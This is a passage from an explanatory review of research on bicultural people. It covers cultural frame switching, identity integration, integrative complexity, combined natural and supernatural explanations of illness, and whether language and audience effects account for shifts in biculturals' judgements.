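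This is hard to reconcile with the 2002 finding if BII is a single quality. In the priming studies, the judgements of people high in BII changed with the cue, while in the Canadian studies people with integrated identities described themselves as much the same whichever group they were with. This may partly be because explaining an event differs from describing one's own personality. A person can feel like the same person all day while explaining other people's behaviour differently at home and at work. People with high scores may also differ from one another, with some having two frames they are comfortable with and others only one.

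### What switching does to wellbeing

Evidence is mixed on whether switching is a sign of good adjustment, even if people who feel their cultures are compatible switch more smoothly. *The impact of cultural frame switching on wellbeing* (Garcha, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 studies with 2,657 participants. All the reports of benefits came from interviews and focus groups, where people said that switching helped them get on with relatives, colleagues and the wider society. One executive of Indian background, raised partly in the United States, said that adjusting to work in Malaysia had been easy because "I just switched on my Indian button". Some interviewees also described drawbacks, such as feeling that they were hiding part of themselves.

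The studies with numerical measures consistently linked switching to harm. In a Canadian study of 1,143 people from immigrant backgrounds, those who reported more switching also reported slightly more low mood and anxiety (correlations of .17 and .16). Among 870 Hispanic Americans, the correlation with low mood was .37. The review's largest correlations, −.95 with self-esteem and −.97 with life satisfaction among 21 people in Luxembourg, are unreliable. The confidence intervals printed beside them are entirely positive, so there must be an error.

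Four of the five quantitative studies used questionnaires about how people manage their identities, and did not test whether anyone's judgement changed after a cultural cue. Their results therefore apply to people who see themselves as switching, who may not be the people whose explanations change most. The direction of cause is also unclear. People who reported more switching reported more discrimination, which could both lower their mood and give them a reason to act differently in different company.

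In the remaining study, an experiment, participants rated how authentic they had felt on an occasion they described. On a 7-point scale, the average was 4.37 among those who described an occasion when they would have behaved differently with their other cultural group, and 4.99 among those who described an occasion without switching. In *Feeling at Home in Two Cultural Worlds*, Mok (2022) argues that people low in BII feel untrue to themselves when they conform to one of their own cultural groups, while people high in BII feel authentic doing so. If so, an average across all biculturals combines people who find switching a strain with people who don't.

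### Comfortable with both and still inconsistent

People who feel that their two cultures are compatible seem to follow cultural cues more readily, while people who have merged the cultures into a hybrid frame should not respond to the cues at all. Fitzsimmons (2013), in *Multicultural Employees*, makes a related distinction between how integrated a person's cultural identities are and how many the person has, so someone with two well-integrated identities still has two. We can't predict from a high integration score whether a person will switch, because Benet-Martínez and her colleagues found high scores among people who switched in line with the cue, while Martin and Shao found them among people who did not switch.

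Neither result shows that a person has reconciled conflicting claims. Someone high in BII could still blame a murder on the killer's nature when talking at work and on the killer's relatives when talking at a family dinner, and feel comfortable each time. The BII questionnaire covers identities and ways of doing things, so a person could report perfect harmony without ever comparing the two explanations.

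A person with a hybrid frame would at least give the same answer in any company. Someone from a mixed home might always say that killings come partly from the killer's temper and partly from his family's neglect. But a child can absorb that combination as uncritically as another child absorbs either half. The combination may also be wrong about a particular case, if the man had a devoted family or had never been violent before. To find out, the person would have to examine how much each cause contributed in that case, and having a hybrid frame doesn't mean that they will.

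Zhang, Noels and colleagues argue that people who integrate two cultural identities must first recognise that the cultures could conflict, and then resolve the contradictions. In their studies, people with more integrated identities were less inclined to accept contradiction and change in themselves. But this was a correlation, and they acknowledge that a dislike of contradiction could instead lead people to integrate. The contradictions were also about the self, such as being both outgoing and shy, and not about why events happen. They cite an earlier study in which less integrated Chinese Americans described their cultures in more complex ways. Perhaps people who feel conflict have noticed disagreements between their cultures that more comfortable people have missed.

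Sometimes both cultures apply in the same situation, and switching between them doesn't help. Garcha and colleagues quote a genetic counselling student of Indian background who had to speak to patients in their seventies from her own community. She had been raised to defer to older people and not to talk about cancer or breasts, and she knew of no Punjabi word for "ovary". Her job required her to discuss these subjects clearly. If she had followed only one set of expectations, she would have failed either as a counsellor or as a respectful younger woman, so she had to work out how to be both in the same conversation.

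## The case that both frames can be used on one question

The genetic counselling student couldn't rely on her surroundings to choose a frame, because the clinic called for one and the patient for the other. If Hong and colleagues are right that two conflicting theories cannot guide thought at the same time, she could at best switch between the two frames during the appointment. Other psychologists argue that people can compare two perspectives on the same question and reach an answer that draws on both.

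The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues' experiments mostly involved quick interpretations, such as a first impression of some cartoon fish. A person who spends ten minutes on a question has time to look at it through one frame, then the other, and then think about how the two results fit together. Even if only one frame guides each moment of thought, the conclusion could still depend on both. The important questions are whether people compare the two results and what makes them do so.

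### Noticing and connecting

Integrative complexity measures how far someone's reasoning recognises several perspectives and connects them. Trained coders read what a person has written or said and score it from 1 to 7. They look for differentiation, which means recognising more than one side to an issue or treating more than one view of it as legitimate, and for integration, which means linking those views. An answer with neither scores 1, one with differentiation alone scores 3, and one with both scores 5. A 7 also requires a more general principle that governs the links. Coders use the even numbers for answers that fall in between.

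Suppose someone has to explain why a nurse walked out mid-shift. "She's selfish, and responsible people don't do that" would score 1. So would "Her manager drove her out", because coders ignore which explanation a person prefers. An answer that scores 3 might be "She has a temper, but the ward had also been short of staff for months." An answer that scores 5 could be "The staff shortage explains why she wanted to leave, and her temper explains why she left mid-shift instead of giving notice."

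The last two answers mention the same causes, but only the second explains what each contributed. An answer that scores a 7 might add that group pressure usually determines whether people leave and character determines how they leave, so how much each cause matters depends on which of the two is being explained.

An answer that scores 5 comes close to integrating two frames in the strict sense, but the coders would give the same score to someone with a hybrid frame who was repeating a combination learned in childhood.

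### Answering to two audiences

Tadmor and Tetlock, in *Biculturalism* (2006), proposed an account of how people come to reason this way. The process begins when someone enters a new culture. Habits that newcomers seldom had to think about at home now draw frowns and glares, so they start to pay deliberate attention to things they used to filter out. An East Asian who moves to the United States, for example, may begin to notice how much Americans define themselves by personal accomplishments.

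The next step depends on accountability, the need to justify one's thoughts and actions to people who matter. Some newcomers answer to an audience that shares one cultural outlook, while others answer to a mixed audience with at least two. The audience need not be present, because people internalise the voices of those they feel close to. Tadmor and Tetlock cite research on Yugoslavian children in Australia, in which children with friends from both cultures became more bicultural over time than those with friends from only one. An expatriate whose job is to mediate between head office and local staff also answers to a mixed audience.

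A mixed audience produces dissonance, the discomfort of having conflicting commitments. Harmony and independence are hard to weigh against each other, and giving up either one hurts. Choosing one can also feel like letting down the people who value the other. Someone with a single audience feels little of this, because one set of values clearly matters more.

Tadmor and Tetlock expect these two people to resolve their conflicts differently. The person with little dissonance can emphasize one culture's values and dismiss the other's. That doesn't work with a mixed audience, where someone will always have a good reply. A person who expects criticism from both sides has to weigh the two views in advance and look for rules about "when, why, and to what degree, one value should prevail over another", a phrase from Tetlock's earlier work.

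If such a solution works, the person will tend to use the approach again. A Chinese American who has reconciled honesty with saving face may treat a later conflict between showing emotion and staying professional with colleagues as the same sort of problem. Over many such conflicts, the person internalises both cultures, and complex reasoning becomes a habit.

This happens only if the two cultures differ moderately. If they are very similar, the newcomer has little to resolve. If they are very different, Tadmor and Tetlock expect people to put off decisions, pass them to someone else or fall back on rigid responses.

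Tadmor and Tetlock also object to the idea that biculturals feel no dissonance because only one culture guides them at a time. Frame-switching researchers had shown participants cues from one culture or the other but never both, which limited the chance of conflict. The criticism is fair, because experiments that present one cue at a time cannot test whether two frames could work together.

But their account is about people who are still becoming bicultural, and they suggest that once the process is complete, the two cultures may stay separate without conflict. Connected reasoning might then be a stage in learning a second culture, after which people go back to using one culture's frame at a time. That would be hard to reconcile with their claim that complex reasoning becomes a habit.

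They also assume, for simplicity, that a person's audience stays the same, though they acknowledge that people often answer to different audiences at work and at home. The Mexican American student faced two audiences, but one at a time. If the student wasn't thinking about home while at school, then on their account the student would feel little dissonance and have little reason to connect the two outlooks. A single birthday party with both grandparents and school friends might do more to make the student compare the outlooks than a year of going back and forth between home and school.

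### People who had lived abroad

The 2006 article contained no data. Tadmor and Tetlock published tests in 2009 with Kaiping Peng, who had helped to devise the fish task. *Getting the Most Out of Living Abroad* (Tadmor, Galinsky and Maddux, 2012) reports that in these tests, Asian Americans who identified with both cultures reasoned in more complex ways than those who identified with only one, whether or not the topic was cultural. Tadmor also interviewed 100 Israelis working in the United States, mainly in Silicon Valley, and found the same difference in how they talked about culture and about work.

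In an experiment that was also part of the 2009 work, researchers primed some Asian Americans to think in a bicultural way and others to think like someone with one culture. The first group showed a stronger preference for complex thinking. This is the most direct evidence that taking a bicultural approach causes the difference, although the experiment measured people's preference for complex thinking rather than whether they did it.

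Tadmor and colleagues used the Israeli interviews again in 2012, along with two samples of business students who had lived abroad. Participants rated how similar they were to people in their home country and to people in their host country. The students answered three of these questions, about identity, worldview and values, while the Israelis answered 20, which also covered topics such as language and social customs. Coders who did not know the hypotheses scored the Israelis' interview answers for complexity, and two trained coders scored the students' essays for it.

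| Sample | What the coders scored | Effect of combined identification (β) | Average, identified with both cultures | Average, identified with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 students at a European business school | Six essays on personal experiences and similar topics | .58 | 2.67 | 2.39 |
| 54 students at an American business school | One essay on trade with countries that deny civil liberties | .37 | 3.07 | 2.10 |
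| 100 Israelis working in the United States | Answers to 12 interview questions | .47 | 2.90 | 2.54 |

The β column shows how strongly complexity depended on the combination of the two identifications, beyond what each contributed separately. Tadmor and colleagues also pooled the three samples and, with their control variables included, found a correlation of .52, which is strong for research of this kind.

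The people who identified with both cultures still averaged only about 3 or slightly less, and a score of 3 means that someone has recognised two perspectives without connecting them. Some of their answers may well have reached 5, and Tadmor and colleagues report that biculturals in the 2009 research both noticed and connected perspectives more often. But if these people usually connected the perspectives they noticed, their averages should have been much closer to 5. The studies therefore support a difference between people with one cultural allegiance and people with two, but they don't show that people with two typically connect the perspectives they recognise.

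*Do Experiences Studying Abroad Promote Dialectical Thinking?* reports that Chinese international students who had just recalled their time abroad were more accepting of scientific statements that seemed to conflict than students who had been thinking about their hometown culture. The first group found both statements more convincing and liked them more. This illustrates the gap, because someone can be persuaded by both statements without ever asking how both could be true.

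People who identified with neither culture also scored higher than people who identified with only one. Tadmor and colleagues had made no prediction about this group, but they attribute its higher scores to balance. Someone with no favourite culture has no reason to defend one against the other, and may pick what seems best from each.

This is plausible, but it means that a high score doesn't require a strong attachment to two cultures. It also suggests another explanation for the results. People who habitually see two sides to everything might be reluctant to say they resemble one nation much more than another. They would then rate themselves as similar to both nations or to neither, and they would write complex essays even if living abroad had not affected their reasoning.

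Tadmor and colleagues acknowledge that their 2012 design could not establish cause. People who already reason in complex ways may find it easier to become bicultural. The studies also measured identification, not accountability, so they didn't test the step the model depends on most, the pressure to satisfy two audiences.

### Changes over time

Studies that follow people over time give better evidence about cause. Tadmor and colleagues cite one in which people living abroad gained more in complexity over 12 months than a comparison group that stayed home. Maddux, Bivolaru and colleagues (2013), in *Expanding Opportunities by Opening Your Mind*, followed 115 students through a 10-month business degree with classmates from dozens of countries. The students wrote an essay at the beginning and end about the pros and cons of working in multicultural teams. Their average complexity rose from 1.56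 to 2.30, and it rose more among those who said they had learned about new cultures and adapted to them (β = .27).

Students who started with higher scores did not later report more engagement with other cultures. This makes it less likely that complex thinkers had sought out more contact with foreigners. But the students rated their own engagement at the end of the course, in the same survey as the second essay. Those whose thinking about cultural differences had become more complex might have remembered learning more about them.

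There was also no comparison group outside the programme, and anyone who works in multicultural teams for ten months will have more to write about them. The final average was still below 3. Most of these students had probably got better at seeing two sides, and fewer had learned to connect them.

Taking time to think seems to help integration regardless of cultural background. In an experiment reported in *A conditional threat-regulation model*, writing about a topic deliberatively rather than intuitively raised integrative complexity, and raised it more when the topic was an ongoing threat. This suggests that the fish task, which calls for a quick impression, is poorly suited to detecting integration.

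### Conflict and richer descriptions

Tadmor and Tetlock propose that people reason in more complex ways because they have felt a conflict and had to deal with it. If so, biculturals who feel that their two cultures clash should do more connected thinking than those who feel at ease with both. In *Exploring the Consequences of Biculturalism*, Benet-Martínez and Lee (2009) describe two studies relevant to this prediction, first published with Janxin Leu in 2006.

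In the first study, 100 Chinese Americans who had immigrated from Chinese societies and 79 Anglo-Americans looked at pictures and wrote ten statements about American culture, Chinese culture or natural landscapes. Two coders rated each statement from 1 to 5 on ten features, which a statistical analysis grouped into three qualities. The first was density, which covered the number of words and distinct ideas, references to time and overall complexity. The second was abstractness, and the third was differentiation and integration, which covered whether a statement considered several perspectives and compared or contrasted them.

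The biculturals wrote denser and more abstract descriptions of the two cultures than the Anglo-Americans did, with their descriptions of landscapes as the baseline. Benet-Martínez and Lee attribute this to practice. People who switch between cultures every day have to watch for cues and learn what each culture expects, so they come to know both cultures in more detail, including the mainstream one.

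Biculturals scored slightly higher overall on differentiation and integration, the quality closest to integrative complexity (1.36 against 1.22). The researchers had expected the advantage to be limited to cultural topics, as expertise is usually limited to its own subject, but they found no reliable sign of this. The result fits Tadmor and Tetlock's idea of a general habit somewhat better, though the difference accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores.

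The second study compared 261 Chinese American biculturals with one another. Those low in bicultural identity integration, who felt more opposition between their cultures, wrote more complex descriptions of those cultures than those high in it. Their descriptions were denser and more abstract, but the result is weakest for the quality that matters most here. Again, the difference did not extend to descriptions of landscapes.

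People low in identity integration averaged 1.32 on differentiation and integration, and people high in it averaged 1.26. Benet-Martínez and Lee count this as support for their hypothesis because the pattern across the three topics differed between the groups. But the comparison that tested their prediction had a p-value of .12, so a difference that large could easily arise by chance. The clearest result, which accounted for about 5% of the variation, was for density, and a person can raise that score partly by writing longer sentences. The study is good evidence that people who feel conflict between their cultures have more to say about them, but weak evidence that they connect the two better.

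The participants also rated their sense of conflict after writing the descriptions, and listing differences between Chinese and American life might have made some of them feel more torn. The rating combined conflict with distance, as in the 2002 priming studies, so either could be responsible.

Benet-Martínez and Lee suggest that conflicted biculturals may fall into a bad mood when they think about their cultures, which tends to make people more analytical, or that they watch cultural cues closely for fear of making a mistake. Tadmor and Tetlock suggest instead that people low in identity integration may still be becoming bicultural and have yet to resolve the tension. If conflict is a stage, the same people should feel more comfortable after some years and keep their complex view of both cultures. If vigilance is what makes their descriptions of the cultures complex, those descriptions should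 become simpler as the worry fades. A study that followed biculturals for several years could distinguish between these two explanations.

Whichever explanation is right, neither comfort nor discomfort with two cultures is a good sign that someone has connected them.

### Witchcraft and the virus

The best evidence that people can use two frames on one question comes from research on illness. In work published in 2008, Cristine Legare, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, and Susan Gelman studied explanations of AIDS in South Africa, where biomedicine and traditional healing are both widely available. According to UT Austin's *People Merge Supernatural and Scientific Beliefs When Reasoning With the Unknown* (2012), 366 people heard stories about characters with AIDS, then accepted or rejected several biological and supernatural explanations of how they had caught the virus.

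People of all ages accepted a biological explanation for at least one event. Children often accepted supernatural explanations such as witchcraft too, and all adults did. This goes against the common assumption that such beliefs fade as people learn more about biology. In *The coexistence of natural and supernatural explanations across cultures and development* (2012), Legare and colleagues reviewed similar research on illness, death and the origin of species, and concluded that individuals use both kinds of explanation for the same events.

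They distinguished several ways of doing so. A person may use a different explanation for each aspect of an event, which they call target-dependent thinking. For example, the virus explains how a man fell ill, and witchcraft explains why it happened to him and not his brother. The anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard similarly argued that supernatural explanations often address questions that scientific ones leave open. If the man's sister says explicitly that each explanation answers a different question, she has integrated them. If she just talks about the virus when a doctor asks how he caught it and about witches when her aunt asks why he was the one who fell ill, she is alternating between explanations in response to the question.

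In synthetic thinking, a person accepts both causes without working out how they relate. *Interdisciplinary and Cross-Cultural Perspectives on Explanatory Coexistence* gives the example of someone who explains a case of AIDS by both witchcraft and risky sex. Integrated thinking joins the two in one causal story. The university's account, carried by Medical Xpress (2012), quotes a participant who did this: "A witch can put an HIV-infected person in your path." In this explanation, the virus still causes the disease, but a witch causes the person to meet someone who carries it.

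The same account reports that 38% of the adults put both causes side by side, 57% combined them, and 26% thought the illness could come from either one. These figures add up to 121%, so if they are right, some adults must have shown more than one pattern. They are too rough to show how common each pattern is, but they suggest that joining two explanations is neither rare nor limited to business students who learned to do it abroad.

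The method helped reveal this because participants could accept or reject each explanation separately, whereas the students rated the fish on a single scale. Someone might accept every explanation just to be agreeable, but that wouldn't lead them to tell a story in which a witch causes an infection. That story uses both frames in one sentence, so conflicting frames can at least contribute to the same considered judgement.

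It is less clear whether the participants combined the two explanations themselves. They lived in communities where people talked about both witches and viruses, and the story of a witch who arranges an infection may already have been circulating. Anyone who learned that story whole could give a hybrid explanation without comparing the two. Researchers could test this by giving people two familiar explanations for an unfamiliar event, one that no existing story covers, and seeing whether they connect them.

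### Connected and mistaken

The story of the witch also shows the main weakness of integrative complexity as a measure of good thinking. The story links two causes and gives each a role, so it would count as integration under the coding rules. A person who says only that a virus causes AIDS would score 1, even though that answer is better. Removing the witch from the first answer would improve its reasoning.

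Coders deliberately judge the structure of an answer rather than its content, so that they can compare people who disagree without rewarding their own opinions. A high score is therefore not evidence that the perspectives deserved to be combined. Sometimes both sides are partly right, but when one side is wrong, a person who feels accountable to both may still look for a compromise because it will offend nobody.

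The outcomes that researchers have linked to complexity do little to show whether more complex thinkers are right more often. Tadmor and colleagues found that students with higher complexity scores thought of more uses for a brick in two minutes. Among the Israelis, complexity correlated .45 with rate of promotion and .51 with managerial reputation, as rated by one colleague or other business contact. Maddux and colleagues found that students whose complexity had increased received more job offers. People can achieve these outcomes by being inventive or impressing others, without being right more often.

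*A conditional threat-regulation model* also links higher complexity to lower acceptance of stereotypes, which is somewhat closer to accuracy. A better test would score how complex people's explanations of events are and then check them against the events' known causes, or ask people for predictions and see whether they come true.

Complex reasoning also has drawbacks. Tadmor and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who reason this way can get bogged down in insignificant details. Maddux and colleagues mention evidence that others may see them as less conscientious and more narcissistic. One remedy Tadmor and colleagues discuss is learning when a simple answer will do. This requires a judgement about the question itself, and a person may not get that judgement from either culture.

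The nurse might have walked out because her son's school had called to say he had broken his arm. In that case, neither her temper nor the staff shortage made her leave. The answers that scored 5 and 1 would be equally wrong, but the coders would have no reason to change either score.

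## The case that language and audience explain the shifts

Suppose a colleague of the nurse who walked out speaks Spanish at home and English at work. She tells her mother in Spanish that the ward drove the nurse out, and tells her manager in English that the nurse lacked commitment. A frame-switching researcher would take this as a sign that she interprets the event in two ways. A sceptic would say that she may have had one opinion and tailored each answer to her listener, since her mother enjoys stories about bad employers and her manager doesn't. Some of the difference may also come from how the two languages express blame.

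On this reading, biculturals' answers change with the cue, but they don't switch to a second worldview. The sceptic explains the change using only things that people with one culture also do, such as being tactful, and things that happen to anyone who learned a language at school. If these are enough to explain the experiments, we don't need to suppose that biculturals have two sets of assumptions about why people act.

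### Fitting the answer to the listener

Impression management is the attempt to control what others think of us. Biculturals are well equipped for it because they know what two different audiences expect.

West, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *The Potential Cost of Cultural Fit*, describe two earlier studies in which personality seemed to change with the language or the interviewer. Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues (2006) found that Mexican Americans described their personalities more like monocultural Mexicans when answering in Spanish and more like mainstream Americans when answering in English. Chen and Bond (2010) found that Hong Kong Chinese people acted more extraverted with an American interviewer and less open with a Chinese one.

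The behaviour of Chen and Bond's participants matched what people in Hong Kong see as each group's typical personality. A person only needs to know the stereotype to behave this way. Someone who thinks of Americans as outgoing may talk more to an American out of politeness, then become quiet again when the American leaves. An American frame that made people feel outgoing would produce the same behaviour in the interview, so the study can't separate the two explanations. But we would expect people to adapt in a conversation with a stranger anyway.

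Questionnaires have an audience too, since a student given a form in English may assume that an English speaker will read it. Lee, Oyserman and Bond (2010), in *Am I doing better than you*, found that how favourably bilinguals compare themselves with others depends on whether a researcher asks in English or Chinese. Tactful people often adjust this sort of claim, so someone who boasts less in Chinese may have the same private opinion of their abilities in both languages.

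People can also adjust in the opposite direction. A Hong Kong student answering an English questionnaire about family duty may feel that the researcher expects a Westernised young person, and may give more traditional answers than they would in Chinese. Psychologists call this ethnic affirmation, as opposed to cultural accommodation, which is a shift towards the culture of the language. Ethnic affirmation resembles the contrast response of people low in bicultural identity integration, who explained an event in a more Chinese way after seeing American icons. But a sceptic would say that the student is asserting their identity, and that their view of family duty is the same in both languages.

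Kemmelmeier and Cheng (2004), in *Language and Self-Construal Priming*, tested whether language affects how far students in Hong Kong see themselves as independent individuals or as members of groups. This is close to a question about values, because people who see themselves mainly as group members tend to give the group's wishes more weight. The language of the questionnaire made no difference to how interdependent the students said they were, although a Chinese frame should have raised that score. The result doesn't clearly favour the sceptic either, since accommodation by some students could have cancelled out affirmation by others.

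A sceptic can explain any result by appealing to accommodation when answers follow the language and to affirmation when they go against it. Frame-switching researchers can do the same with assimilation and contrast. Both sides would do better to say in advance what should make the shift disappear, and privacy is a good candidate. Researchers could give everyone the same cue, then tell half the participants that someone from the cued culture will read their signed answers and the other half that their answers are anonymous. The shift should be smaller in the anonymous group if people are managing impressions, and about the same in both groups if the cue changes how they see an event.

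### Describing oneself in two languages

Answers in two languages are comparable only if the questions mean the same thing in both. Researchers usually check this by back-translation, in which a second translator turns the translated questionnaire back into the original language. Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004) explain in *Is It Culture or Is It Language* that this isn't enough, because Chinese has two words for "pride", one mostly negative in connotation and the other only positive, and either would come back into English as "pride". Someone who admits to pride in English but denies it in Chinese may just be responding to the negative word.

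Grammar can cause the same problem in questions about blame. *Bicultural bilinguals* gives the example of "I broke my arm", which English speakers can use for an accident. In Korean or Japanese, the same construction would suggest that the speaker did it on purpose, so people might say that the arm broke. Keeping the English construction in a translated story could therefore make the main character look more responsible. Readers who then blame the character more are judging a different story, and they may be applying the same theory of behaviour to both versions.

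A recent study of personality helps show a further weakness of self-ratings. In *Language Dominance and Cultural Identity Predict Variation in Self-Reported Personality* (2025), 133 Hispanic bilingual adults completed the same personality inventory in English and in Spanish. The researchers also measured each person's dominant language and how strongly they identified with American and Hispanic culture. If English brings out an American frame, people answering in English should describe themselves more as those with a strong American identity do, but only one of the four traits clearly fits this prediction.

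| Trait | How answers differed by language | How answers differed by identity | Does it fit an American frame in English? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Higher in English | Higher with a stronger American identity | Yes |
| Neuroticism | Higher in English | Lower with a stronger American identity | No |
| Agreeableness | Higher in English | Higher with a stronger Hispanic identity | No |
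| Extraversion | Higher in the person's dominant language | Higher with a stronger American identity | Only for people who are dominant in English |

The comparison is imperfect because the traits that go with identifying as American may not be the ones an American frame would bring out. Still, the extraversion result has a much simpler explanation. People who have to search for words talk less, and they may remember this when they rate their own talkativeness on a questionnaire.

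The result for agreeableness may come from a change in the standard of comparison. People judge how agreeable they are by comparing themselves with others, and a questionnaire in English may lead them to compare themselves with Americans. A woman who thinks her Mexican relatives are warmer than her American colleagues could rate herself as very agreeable in English and average in Spanish. Both ratings could be accurate, and they would differ even though her view of herself had not changed. The study did not test this explanation.

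### Monkeys, pandas and bananas

Ji and colleagues used a task that avoids many of these problems. They showed people three words, such as "monkey", "panda" and "bananas", and asked which two were most closely related. Pairing the monkey with the panda is categorical, because both are animals, while pairing it with the bananas is relational, because monkeys eat bananas. Americans tend to choose categorical pairs and Chinese people relational ones, and neither choice is likely to impress anyone.

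In the first study, 119 students in Beijing and 131 Chinese students at the University of Michigan did the task in either Chinese or English, while 43 European Americans did it in English. Ji and colleagues subtracted the number of categorical pairs from the number of relational pairs across ten sets of words, so a positive score means a preference for relational pairs.

The language affected the scores of students from mainland China and Taiwan. In Beijing, the average score was 3.24 in Chinese and 1.63 in English. Among mainland students in Michigan, it was 4.64 in Chinese and slightly below zero in English, though that comparison included only about 25 people. Students from Hong Kong and Singapore showed no reliable difference between the two languages. They scored about the same on English tests as the other Chinese students in Michigan, so general ability in English does not explain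 the contrast.

The first study did not establish that the groups responded differently to language, because the difference fell short of statistical significance. The second study is more convincing. Ji and colleagues had 57 students in Beijing and 59 in Hong Kong do the task once in each language, about two weeks apart, with word sets that no longer favoured relational answers. The Beijing students again gave more relational answers in Chinese. The Hong Kong students preferred relational answers equally in both languages, and this time the difference in how the groups responded to language was clear (p = .002).

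This is some of the best evidence against the sceptic, because the same individuals reasoned differently about the same kind of material. The Hong Kong result also counts against translation as the explanation. Written Chinese is largely the same in both places, so if the Chinese word for "related" made readers more likely to think of relationships, it should have had that effect on the Hong Kong students too.

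Ji and colleagues explain the difference by how people learn their languages. Children in Hong Kong typically start English at about three and use it alongside Chinese, so both languages may draw on one set of concepts, which is close to the idea of a hybrid frame. Mainland students typically started English after primary school and used it mostly in the classroom, which may have left them with two sets. An English questionnaire may be too ordinary in Hong Kong to remind students of the West, while a picture of the Statue of Liberty still does. That would explain why the Hong Kong students' answers stayed steady while participants in the picture experiments appeared to switch.

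The language affected only the students for whom English was a foreign language. When mainland students in Michigan answered in English, they lost their preference for relationships but did not acquire the American preference for categories. Perhaps working in a foreign language just weakened their usual way of thinking, rather than bringing in an American one.

Ji and colleagues wanted to test Americans who could read Chinese but could not find enough of them. Testing that group might not have settled the question anyway, because a foreign language could weaken the Americans' habits too. A better test would use students in Beijing who have learned Japanese. Japanese people also tend to attend to relationships, so if language acts as a cultural cue, answering in Japanese should leave the students' preference for relational pairs largely unchanged. If it weakened this preference as much as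 English did, the foreignness of the language would be the better explanation.

### A foreign language without a second culture

The foreign-language effect is a change in people's judgements when they use a language they know well but learned mainly through formal education. According to *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), the usual explanation is that a foreign language evokes weaker emotions. Words such as "death" and "cancer" cause a smaller bodily reaction in a language learned at school after about the age of seven. People also find recycled wastewater less disgusting and judge crimes less severely in a foreign language.

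Most research on moral choice uses dilemmas in which killing one person would save several others. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a man into its path. People are somewhat more willing to push him when they read the dilemma in a foreign language.

People who learn a second language need not have absorbed its culture, but the language might still remind them of it. Researchers tested this by giving moral dilemmas in both languages to native Spanish speakers who had learned English and native English speakers who had learned Spanish. Both groups were more willing to sacrifice one person when they read the dilemmas in their foreign language. If each language had evoked its own culture's morality, the groups should have shifted in opposite directions. Someone can therefore give different moral answers in two languages without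 having two moral outlooks.

The effect is small. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined 46 samples totaling 9,672 participants and found an average difference of 0.23 standard deviations. The difference was 0.32 for dilemmas like the footbridge, in which the person acts directly on the victim, and they found no reliable effect for less personal dilemmas. A later meta-analysis by Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), *Not all bilinguals are the same*, confirmed the effect for footbridge dilemmas and found that people more proficient in the foreign language were less likely to choose the sacrifice. But *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, cites a meta-analytic estimate for personal dilemmas that is below the usual benchmark for a small effect.

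Even the larger estimate, a difference of 0.32 standard deviations, is modest. In a random pair of people, one using a foreign language and one using their native language, the foreign-language user would favour the sacrifice more about 59 times in 100. The corresponding figure for the original fish pictures was 61. A change of language alone may therefore shift judgements about as much as the cultural pictures were supposed to, and the usual explanation for that shift doesn't involve a second culture.

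Some recent studies have found no effect. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the moral foreign language effect*, found that language made no significant difference to how 255 Chinese–English bilinguals responded to 14 dilemmas. They had chosen dilemmas that readers found upsetting and hard to resolve, which should have favored an effect that depends on emotion. Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023), in *Meanness trumps language*, found no difference between Catalan and Spanish among 52 students who had been highly proficient in both since childhood. This is less surprising because neither language was really foreign to them. The result also resembles the Hong Kong students' steady answers in the grouping task.

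The emotional explanation is uncertain too. *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational, or Just Less Capable*, a philosophical paper, cites tests in which a foreign language reduced distress, but this reduction did not explain the change in moral choices. It suggests instead that a foreign language changes which reasons and norms come readily to mind. This is closer to Hong and colleagues' account, in which cues change which ideas are accessible, but a foreign language may make someone's only set of norms harder to recall, while a cultural cue is supposed to bring up a second set.

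The foreign-language effect is a good sceptical explanation for some studies but not all. It can't explain why pictures would change people's answers when the language stays the same. Many biculturals also grew up with both languages, so neither is foreign to them. And the effect is usually absent from emotionally neutral problems, so it is a weak explanation for shifts in whether people pair monkeys with bananas.

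### Chinese images and clumsier English

Zhang, Morris and two colleagues (2013) looked for an effect that nobody would produce on purpose. In *Heritage-culture images disrupt immigrants' second-language processing through triggering first-language interference*, they had Chinese immigrants in the United States speak English to a Chinese or a Caucasian face. The immigrants spoke less fluently to the Chinese face, although they felt more comfortable, so nerves are an unlikely explanation. European Americans showed neither effect.

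The immigrants might still have been making an extra effort for the Caucasian face. According to The Tico Times' *Trying to learn a foreign language* (2013), the researchers therefore replaced the faces with cultural icons and asked participants to make up a story in English. Those who saw Chinese icons, such as the Great Wall, produced 16% fewer words per minute. Smithsonian Magazine's *Seeing pictures of home can make it harder to speak* also describes a naming task in which 85 Chinese-speaking students, who had been in the country for about three months, were more likely to use literal translations after seeing Chinese images. Some called pistachios "happy nuts", the literal meaning of the Chinese name.

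This finding is good evidence against the idea that biculturals are merely performing, because clumsier English makes a poor impression on almost any audience. More likely, the images made Chinese words more accessible, and these interfered with the English ones.

Yang and Yang (2013), in *Does Bilingual Fluency Moderate the Disruption Effect of Cultural Cues*, objected that words per minute is a crude measure of fluency because it leaves out pauses, grammar and vocabulary range. They also argued that participants in one experiment had good reason to rely on Chinese, because they had to recognise literal translations of Chinese names. That objection doesn't apply to the naming task, where a literal translation was a mistake. Most importantly, they noted that the participants were recent immigrants, and that highly proficient speakers may be able to keep Chinese words out of their English.

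A later experiment supports the basic effect in bilinguals who had not migrated. *Iconic Native Culture Cues Inhibit Second Language Production in a Non-immigrant Population* (Roychoudhuri, Prasad and Mishra, 2016) reports that Bengali–English bilinguals named objects in English more slowly when the background showed an icon of Bengali culture than when it showed a neutral image. The effect is therefore unlikely to depend on being newly arrived or homesick, but the experiment doesn't show whether it also occurs in highly proficient speakers.

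These experiments measured speech, and participants did not explain anyone's behaviour or say what they valued. They show that a cultural image can bring knowledge to mind even when a person doesn't intend to use it. It's reasonable to suppose that explanations can come to mind in the same way. But once an explanation has occurred to someone, they may still decide, out of tact, whether to voice it.

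People can also adjust to an audience automatically. Many pick up traces of a friend's accent during a long conversation without meaning to. So a bicultural person whose answers change without effort or intention may still be adjusting to their audience.

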